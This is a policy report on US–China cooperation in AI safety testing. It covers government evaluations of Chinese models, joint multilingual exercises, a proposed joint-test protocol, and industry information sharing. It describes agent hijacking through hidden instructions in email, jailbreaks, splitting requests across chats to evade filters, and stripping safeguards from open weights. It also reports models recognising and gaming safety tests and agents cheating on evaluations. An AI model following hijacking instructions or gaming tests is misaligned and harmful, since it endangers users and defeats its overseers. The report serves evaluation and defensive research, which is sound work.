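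A discussion limited to release would also not have covered this summer's accidents, which happened during testing, so the first list of practices could begin before release. It might include sealing the test environment, testing for named dangers, repeating the tests with safeguards removed if the weights will be public, and recording who accepted the remaining risk and why. Each delegation could mark which practices its developers already follow, which they could adopt and which they would refuse.

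## Comparing safety tests and running them jointly

Two teams can agree on a threshold and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it, because scores depend on how testers run the model. American and Chinese institutes have separately tested each other's models since 2025. A network of government institutes that includes CAISI but no Chinese body has learned from experience what goes wrong when several teams run the same test.

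### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, after Trump's AI Action Plan required it to examine them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), some public and some private.

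The most worrying results concerned security. Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse. With one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

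CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered more safety questions. Its main cyber test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Testers give the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and score how powerful an attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

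The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Besides ExploitBench, they used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and the test did not penalize setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected companies.

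The table sorts the main findings by subject. A dash means that CAISI's published summary or report gives no such result.

| Model and date of report | Cyber ability | Safeguards and security | Competitiveness | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Best US model solved over 20% more cyber tasks | Answered 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken, against 8% for US models | A US model cost 35% less for similar performance | Repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
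| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | – | A tenth of DeepSeek R1's downloads after one month | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Estimated 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | – | About eight months behind; cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks | – |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Resisted all public hijacking attacks; never refused to build exploits | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | – |
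| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 32% on ExploitBench; step 17 of 32 in the network attack, against 28.5 for the best US models | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | – | – |

CAISI later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. According to NIST, Z.ai released it on August 14, and CAISI published its assessment on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but none worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so this comparison needs independent confirmation.

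Japan's AI Safety Institute has also tested GLM-5.3. In an evaluation published on October 30, it found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). At least three organizations outside China have therefore examined the model, and a Chinese institute could download the same file and check their results.

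### Separating safety from competition and politics

Only the two middle columns of the table, on cyber ability and safeguards, belong in a safety exchange. Chinese readers may distrust those two because of the other columns. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". A Chinese tester who raised the hijacking result at home would have been citing a document that Lutnick had used to advertise American products.

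CAISI's later reports are easier to use. The three in the table from May to July 2026 give no political results, and CAISI's finding on price changed from favoring an American model to mostly favoring DeepSeek. That change is some evidence that CAISI reports what it measures. If an organizer wants to use a CAISI document, the GLM-5.2 assessment is the best one to start with, partly because it describes its methods in the most detail.

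The figure for how far China lags is useful for safety as well as for judging competitiveness. If open-weight models trail closed ones by eight months, defenders have about eight months after the first closed model with a dangerous skill appears before anyone can download a model with that skill.

CAISI estimates the lag using item response theory, a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two scores. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

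The lag depends a lot on which tasks are tested. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those. On cyber skill alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The UK figure is the better one for planning defenses against hacking.

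The safeguard results have a different problem. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model without extra filters, but it tested the American models through their makers' services, with filters on. CAISI acknowledges this and warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is fair for judging which model a criminal might choose, since a criminal would also run GLM-5.2 without filters. It is less useful for judging whether Chinese developers train their models badly.

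### What Chinese developers and institutes report

Two weeks before CAISI's first report, DeepSeek's researchers published a paper in *Nature* that addressed filters. They rated the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as much better with the company's risk control system around it. The two accounts could both be accurate, because DeepSeek described a service it controls, while CAISI described what anyone who downloads the model can do with it.

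According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results on cyber ability or safeguards for GLM-5.2. It was more open about the next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai itself warned about the model's hacking skill when it delayed releasing the weights. Z.ai also published an ExploitBench score and explained how it measured the score.

That description shows how hard such scores are to compare. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gave it credit for anything it achieved in any of three revisions of each task. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 inside a simpler British tool and does not mention combining results in this way. The tests differed even though both allowed 300 rounds per task. Combining three results can only raise a score or leave it unchanged.

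The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests American and Chinese models side by side. Its first report, in July 2025, included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba and sorted them into the green, yellow and red zones of its framework. No model reached a red zone. All were in the green zone for cyber offense and for doing AI research without control. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, as were some reasoning models for copying themselves or deceiving people. The laboratory could not rule out that models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

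In the 2026 update, Liu and colleagues made the cyber scenarios harder and tested whether one model could persuade another. They also studied agents that become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce several of the risks. Of these subjects, CAISI's public reports on Chinese models cover only cyber offense, so it is the obvious one for comparing existing results. But the laboratory's 2025 cyber result is out of date because it predates every model in the lower half of the table.

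A comparison could also use tests by CAICT, the academy behind AIIA. CAICT has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024 and has tested mainly Chinese models. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, earlier rated the benchmark the best of three Chinese evaluations for regular updates (*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

### The international network's joint exercises

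The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members ran three joint exercises before it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

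The first was a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean testers all ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in method changed the results, as did the techniques teams used to reduce the cost of running the model. Storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, for example, reduces the hardware needed but may slightly change the answers.

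For the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore led nine members in testing two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Another AI model scored the answers, and people checked them. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, though this varied with the type of harm.

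The method had two problems. Literal translations sometimes lost what made a request harmful in its original culture, so the tests were not quite equivalent across languages. The AI judge and the human reviewers also disagreed, more in some languages than in others. If the judge is less reliable in Telugu than in English, a gap between the two scores may come from the judge's errors. The teams concluded that they needed better translation, stricter checks on the judge's instructions and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

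The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused on methods rather than ranking models, because agent tests can differ in many more ways, including the tools, the number of steps and the simulated environment. Final scores can also mislead, because an agent that fails to commit fraud may have refused or may have misunderstood a form. Testers have to read the record of its actions to find out which.

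The United States took part in the pilot but is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises. CAISI has worked with network members since then, as in the Kimi K3 test. NIST has also posted a notice that the network has published key practices and open questions for measurement. A US–China test could adopt those practices without either country endorsing the network.

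### China's absence and Singapore's position

China was not a founding member of the network, and no Chinese institute appears among the participants in the three exercises. Including one would be difficult in practice, partly because the members sent government-backed institutes, while CnAISDA does no testing of its own. The political obstacle is probably greater, since other members would have to consider what the United States would stop sharing if a Chinese institute joined.

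Singapore is the best-placed go-between. Its institute led most of the multilingual work, so it knows how to run the same test in English and Mandarin. Singapore has discussed AI governance with the CAC in an official digital policy dialogue since 2024, and the conferences behind the Singapore Consensus brought together American and Chinese researchers.

Singaporean testers could hold the agreed test package, receive both sides' results and run the test a third time. If Singapore's score matched only one side's, investigators would know to check the other side's test first. Both governments would have to agree to this, and neither has publicly done so. Singapore also needs good relations with both, so it might hesitate to report that one of them had made a serious mistake.

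### Open weights and unequal access

Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it without telling Z.ai. Most leading American models are closed, so outsiders can reach them only through the developer's service and filters. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organizations to register before using the models that are best at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Chinese institutes have even less access, since OpenAI blocks its service in China and Anthropic has barred organizations under Chinese control since September 2025.

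CAISI is in a much better position because it has testing agreements. It ran its capability tests on versions of American models with some safeguards switched off. A Chinese institute cannot repeat those tests, and it cannot always tell which models were tested. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models that averaged 76.2 percent, against Kimi K3's 32.2 percent, were not named.

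Chinese models therefore draw more public criticism because they are open. A closed model with equally weak safeguards might draw less, because fewer people could examine it. The criticism could discourage Chinese developers from publishing weights, or at least from helping foreign testers. But it has a real basis, since Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can remove the safety controls.

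Foreign testers gain less from this openness just after a launch. UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights, and they could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted.

The simplest first joint test would use one open-weight model from each country, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Neither side would need the other's permission. Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, but an American institute can still download its weights because they are free to everyone. But gpt-oss dates from August 2025 and is far weaker than the best American models, so the test would reveal little about the American frontier.

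CAISI could later run the agreed test on a closed model, with the company's consent, and send Shanghai the score. Shanghai would have to take that score on trust, unless software let it submit questions without seeing the model. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for studying data and models without copying them. Export controls might still prevent this.

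### A joint test in nine steps

Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory want to know whether AI agents respect the limits people set for them. A dangerous way to test this would be to see whether an agent steals real passwords or breaks out of its test environment. They could proceed as follows.

1. They choose a harmless stand-in. The agent has to repair a small program and must not open a certain locked folder. The folder contains fake passwords that would make the repair easier. A stand-in is useful only if it predicts the real behavior, so each side checks privately whether models that do badly on it also do badly on its own more sensitive tests.

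2. They fix the model. "GLM-5.3" is not precise enough, because the same model exists at different numerical precisions. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at the lower precision that Z.ai seemed to use for its own customers. The two teams should record the exact file and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

3. They fix the prompts in both languages. On mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Bilingual staff from both teams should translate the tasks and then translate them back, and the first round should use one language.

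4. They fix the tools and the effort. This includes the software that lets the model act, the number of steps, the amount of text it may produce and its access to the internet. Z.ai allowed its agent to visit only a few necessary websites during ExploitBench so that it could not cheat. NIST lists a CAISI research post on agents that cheat in evaluations.

5. They fix the scoring. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent stays out of the folder. A computer can record that without an AI judge. The teams count completed repairs separately, so that an incompetent agent does not pass for an obedient one.

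6. They write down what they expect and how they will analyze the results, then practice on ten tasks that do not count. Practice runs catch broken software before anyone can mistake it for a disagreement.

7. Each team runs the test on its own computers and keeps a full record. Neither discusses scores with the other until both have finished.

8. They exchange results at the same moment. First each sends the hash of its results file, and only then the file itself. A team that changed its results after seeing the other's would no longer match its own hash.

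9. They explain the differences. Each team rescores some of the other's records. If the rescored results agree, the scoring was the same and the difference arose while the model was running. The teams then rerun a few tasks with one setting changed at a time.

The teams should also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, to check whether it noticed the test. A model may stay out of the folder only because it suspects a trap, and two teams could then agree on a score that poorly predicts how it behaves in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models in which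 Neo Research found this.

At least two people at each institute should know the plan, given the turnover at CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three more senior CAISI officials were about to leave.

### When a difference is more than chance

Suppose the American team finds that the agent stayed within its limits in 62 percent of tasks, and the Chinese team finds 55 percent. Each team drew its own 200 tasks at random from a large shared pool. Both tested the same model, so the 7-point gap must come from differences in how hard the drawn tasks were, how the model behaved from run to run, or how the teams ran the test.

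The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance. For two separate samples, it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is each team's score as a fraction and n is its number of tasks:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

By the usual rule, a gap is probably real if it is more than about twice its standard error. This gap is only 1.4 times its standard error, and the 95 percent range for the true gap runs from about −3 to +17 points. The teams should not announce that they disagree or that they agree, because a true gap of zero or of 10 points would fit these results.

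With 1,000 tasks each and the same scores, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. The gap is now 3.2 times its standard error, and the range runs from about 3 to 11 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, so the teams should look for a difference in method. Each team would need roughly 770 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points.

It takes less work to have both teams run the same 200 tasks. Neither team can then have drawn an easier set, and they can compare their results task by task. Suppose both record a pass on 100 tasks and a failure on 66, while only the American team records a pass on 24 and only the Chinese team on 10. The scores are still 62 and 55 percent, but the standard error of the gap is now about 2.9 points. The gap is 2.4 times the standard error, so it is probably real. The teams can also examine the 34 tasks on which their results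 differ.

The published tests often use small samples. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while two American models completed it in six and seven. A gap as large as one against six would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the attempts alone do not quite establish that difference, although the average number of steps supports it. Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of varied tasks. All 41 ExploitBench tasks involve a single piece of browser software, so a model could do well on them and badly on other targets.

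NIST's guidance AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. For a joint test, this means the two sides should decide beforehand whether the score describes only the tasks in the test or a wider class of behavior. A claim about the wider class is more useful to a regulator but more uncertain.

Adding tasks reduces only the effect of chance, not the effect of a different prompt or a biased judge, which can easily move a score by 7 points. CAISI reported a score of 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench on July 8, and 24 percent in a joint report with the British two weeks later. If one institute's results can shift that much within a month, CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory should expect their first scores to differ. They should agree before the test that neither will publish a gap until both have tried to explain it.

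## Linking the Frontier Model Forum and China's AI Industry Alliance

Testers at a public institute can discover that a model's safeguards fail, but often only the developer knows which safeguard failed and what fixed it. American companies share some of this knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Leading Chinese companies have made joint safety promises through the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). A link between the two bodies could spread fixes to developers in both countries, but some AIIA companies have been accused of copying FMF members' models.

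### The FMF's information-sharing agreement

The FMF's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The companies had already shared information in a simpler way. For example, when Anthropic published ways to jailbreak models, the FMF alerted researchers at the other firms. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary.

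It covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, and members may share who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

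The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information. Recipients may use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, find weaknesses in their own systems, improve safeguards and prepare for incidents. They may also use it in safety evaluations, safety research, internal safety policies and the safety-related parts of model training.

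If one member finds that splitting a question about a pathogen across several chats gets past a filter, another could add the trick to its tests and train its own model to resist it. The second member would not be allowed to use the same material to improve its model's knowledge of biology, or to persuade a customer that the first company's product is unsafe.

The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained how. Outsiders cannot tell who may open a shared file or what happens to a company that misuses one.

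Antitrust law matters here because the members compete. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to fix prices or agree to hold back products, and sharing costs, customer lists or release dates can help them do so. Sharing a jailbreak carries much less risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement by all six companies to delay their next models would be far riskier, even if the reason were safety. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bars competitors from agreeing to limit new technology and trade associations from organizing such agreements. Companies in a US–China link should therefore share evidence but decide separately how to respond.

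The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols in the first year. They also produced guidance and test data for questions about biology and cybersecurity that have both harmless and harmful uses. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It has not published the number of reports or an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. Six rivals have evidently kept the scheme going for more than a year, but it is not known how much safer it has made their models.

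In February the FMF planned to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and did not limit the plan to American companies. In June its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee. Even xAI, an American frontier developer, was not among them.

### AIIA's safety commitments

Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. They include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign. The English list is easy to misread because it translates some registered names literally. DeepSeek, for example, appears as "Beijing DeepQuest".

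Each company promised to:

1. appoint a safety leader and a specialized team, set "realistic" risk baselines and take precautions when releasing open-source models
2. have experts attack its models to find faults before each release or update
3. protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks
4. test its infrastructure for weaknesses and prepare for emergencies
5. tell the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry
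6. study the risks of frontier applications such as AI agents and robots, and publish the findings

The testing promise is weaker on severe risks than it first seems. For large models, it gives priority to general reasoning and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, so a company could keep it without testing whether its model helps someone make a weapon.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this text with the commitments that AI developers, including all six FMF members, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The wording is so similar in places that Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The main difference is that only the Seoul signatories agreed to define red lines for severe risks and plan what to do if a model reached them. Singer suggests the Chinese text omits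 this because Beijing wanted to avoid looking restrictive after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text has a specific line on open-source models.

AIIA's voluntary texts can also form the basis of binding rules. Singer traces Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and an industry pledge that AIIA working groups produced in 2019 and 2020. An American company that helps AIIA write a joint practice may therefore be shaping a future Chinese regulation.

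In July 2025, CAICT, which runs AIIA's secretariat, led the release of a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five clauses are essentially unchanged. The sixth now calls for preventing the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" without naming any. It no longer mentions agents or robots. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, AIIA has since addressed agents in separate commitments, which 13 companies signed in February 2026.

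A new seventh clause calls for taking part in global dialogues and sharing experience in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. An organizer writing to AIIA should cite this clause because it gives Chinese participants an official text that supports a meeting. The letter could go to Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president and AIIA's secretary-general. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Yu, at the event where CAICT presented the framework, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those weapons are also one of the FMF's main subjects.

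### Whether companies keep their promises

CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on topics such as their safety teams and evaluation data. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In July, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, and the number of signatories has grown to 22, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry. Concordia AI found the published summaries fairly generic and of little help in judging any one company.

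Nobody seems to have checked whether the disclosures are truthful. In its January 2026 report, CAICT proposes testing as a future way to do so. There is no enforcement either, so the public evidence does not establish whether the 22 companies have kept their promises.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found DeepSeek's absence from the second round of commitments conspicuous. A reader objected in a comment on the article that the July framework was only a plan for later work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the original commitments. The framework supports the first objection, since it presents members of CnAISDA, the network of research institutes, as its initiators and has no company signatures. DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest. Its disclosure is harder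 to confirm, because CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies.

Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. Z.ai, one of those companies, has since helped write a framework with release thresholds for open-weight models, which partly fulfils the commitments.

American companies have their own compliance problems. By July 2026 the world's largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reports on an index of company safety practices. Anthropic received the highest grade in the index, a C+. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral. If the American side asks for proof that Chinese companies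 keep their promises, it should be ready to provide the same proof for American companies.

### The two schemes clause by clause

The FMF agreement covers what companies tell one another in confidence, while AIIA's commitments cover what each company does and what it tells the public. The table pairs each AIIA clause with the closest part of the FMF scheme.

| AIIA clause | Closest part of the FMF scheme | Match |
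|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety team, risk baselines, precautions for open-source models | Use of shared information in internal safety policies | Weak: the FMF describes no duty to have a team or a baseline |
| 2. Attack tests before release or update | Use of shared information in evaluations | Moderate: the FMF concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, AIIA on general reliability |
| 3. Protection of training and user data | Data poisoning, as a vulnerability | Narrow: the FMF scheme does not cover users' privacy in general |
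| 4. Infrastructure tests and emergency plans | Threats, vulnerability assessments, incident response | Strong |
| 5. Public disclosure of abilities, limits and risks | None | None: FMF members share in confidence |
| 6. Frontier research and, since 2025, prevention of abuse | Capabilities of concern, safety research | Moderate: AIIA names no specific weapon or attack |
| 7. International exchange of experience (2025 text only) | Planned sharing with developers outside the FMF | Possible: the FMF's plan names no companies or countries |

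AIIA's commitments contain nothing like the FMF's private exchange of information between companies. CAICT acknowledges in its report that China has no shared platform for this, and that information about vulnerabilities, past cases and defenses is scattered among companies. It cites the FMF as an example of how an industry can share it. CAICT is also building a database of AI vulnerabilities that security companies and independent researchers can contribute to.

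AIIA therefore has little pooled information to exchange for the FMF's, but it has a reason to ask how the FMF's scheme works. The rules of such a scheme, such as who may submit a report and how recipients may use it, are a good first subject because they reveal nothing about any model.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic treats this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the distilled model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

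On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. Lim and Kok name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six. The agencies said the campaigns probably took place with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless". The account records that could help settle the matter belong to the American companies, so the accused companies cannot easily check them.

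DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the first signatories of AIIA's commitments. If AIIA met with the FMF, it would represent companies that the US government accuses of stealing from the FMF's members.

The FMF may also be involved in detecting Chinese distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used it to share detection methods since April 2026, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting. This evidence is second-hand, and the FMF's own paper of May 2026 does not mention distillation. However, such sharing would fit the agreement's "threats" category, and the permitted uses include building profiles of attackers.

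Those uses must serve safety and security, but preventing distillation is partly a commercial aim because it stops competitors from copying a product. If the FMF treats distillation as a security threat, Chinese companies could reasonably wonder what else it treats as one. Before approaching AIIA, the FMF should state publicly whether its agreement covers distillation.

### Other reasons for mistrust

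The FMF has also taken a side in the wider competition between the US and China. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it called for strong American leadership in international standards that "reflect democratic values" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It also argued that more testing would help the government understand how others could use foreign models. According to Lim and Kok, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

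Each side also has reason to suspect the other of military work. The Future of Life Institute notes American allegations that leading Chinese companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have gradually dropped bans on military uses of their models.

Commercial rivalry would make even an honest exchange awkward. Competitors could use a report of a failed safeguard as a sales argument, or a report of one that blocks legitimate requests. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) describes what Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about the attack by OpenAI's agents on his company this summer. Delangue said his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead.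 Participants should agree not to use anything they learn from an exchange in marketing.

### Whether the FMF can share with companies it also watches

Much of the information in a safety report that helps developers also helps someone copying a model. If a report explains how users got around a safeguard and how the developer noticed, a company accused of copying models may learn how to extract more output and avoid detection. That risk might lead FMF members to share less with one another. The FMF warns that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive harm or legal liability.

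Chinese companies would be taking similar risks. The FMF is exploring ways to share information with governments, so a Chinese company's account of a failed safeguard could end up in an American agency's file on that company. The account could also cause the company trouble in China, because AIIA has government ties. The FMF advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report to regulators, and a candid report to AIIA might do that.

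Safety bodies have worked across worse divisions than the one between the US and China. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They agreed to share operating experience because a bad accident anywhere would damage the whole industry. AI developers have a similar interest in one another's safeguards. American companies already build products on Chinese open-weight models, so a Chinese developer's fix to its model can protect American users.

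The heads of two FMF members have also asked for more than this link would provide. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, speaking at the Security Council, called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, then adding ways to verify them, and then a global alert system. Lim and Kok point out that the incident channel between the US and Chinese governments so far has no role for private companies.

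The nuclear comparison still supports a limited link, although power companies in different countries rarely compete for customers and the association did not have to investigate its members for theft. Chinese companies should stay out of the FMF's existing agreement for now, because nobody could enforce its limits on use across the Pacific. The case against sharing is much weaker for a separate arrangement that carries only material both sides have chosen for it. The FMF staff who handle threat data should not run that arrangement, and nothing from the members' channel should pass into it. Distillation should be left to the two governments.

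### A first link in three steps

No direct contact between the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) is on the public record, though the two bodies may have talked privately. The FMF's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three documents about its agreement, and none of them mentions AIIA. CAICT's report discusses the FMF but describes no meeting with it.

The closest thing to a shared project is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which Meserole and two CAICT staff contributed as individuals. Casper and Mindermann list the two CAICT staff, Liu Bo and Hu Naying, along with staff from every FMF member except Amazon. An organizer could start with these people.

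The two bodies would start with published methods, each sending the other a few public documents with written questions about them. AI agents would be a suitable subject, because AIIA has its agent commitments and a companion report to the Singapore Consensus lists ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent only the access its task requires. The FMF could also answer questions about the rules of its sharing scheme.

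This step can begin once each body has named someone to answer questions and lawyers on both sides have confirmed that all the material is public. It should stop if two rounds of answers only repeat the documents, or if either side keeps asking how companies detect suspicious accounts.

A closed workshop could follow, preferably in Singapore. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and others set a precedent in July 2025 with a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Company representatives took part under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

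About five technical staff from each side would be enough for the FMF–AIIA workshop. Antitrust lawyers should approve a written agenda and attend, with the power to stop any talk of prices, customers, computing purchases or release dates. Because some AIIA signatories are on the US Entity List, American participants would also need export-control advice before discussing anything unpublished.

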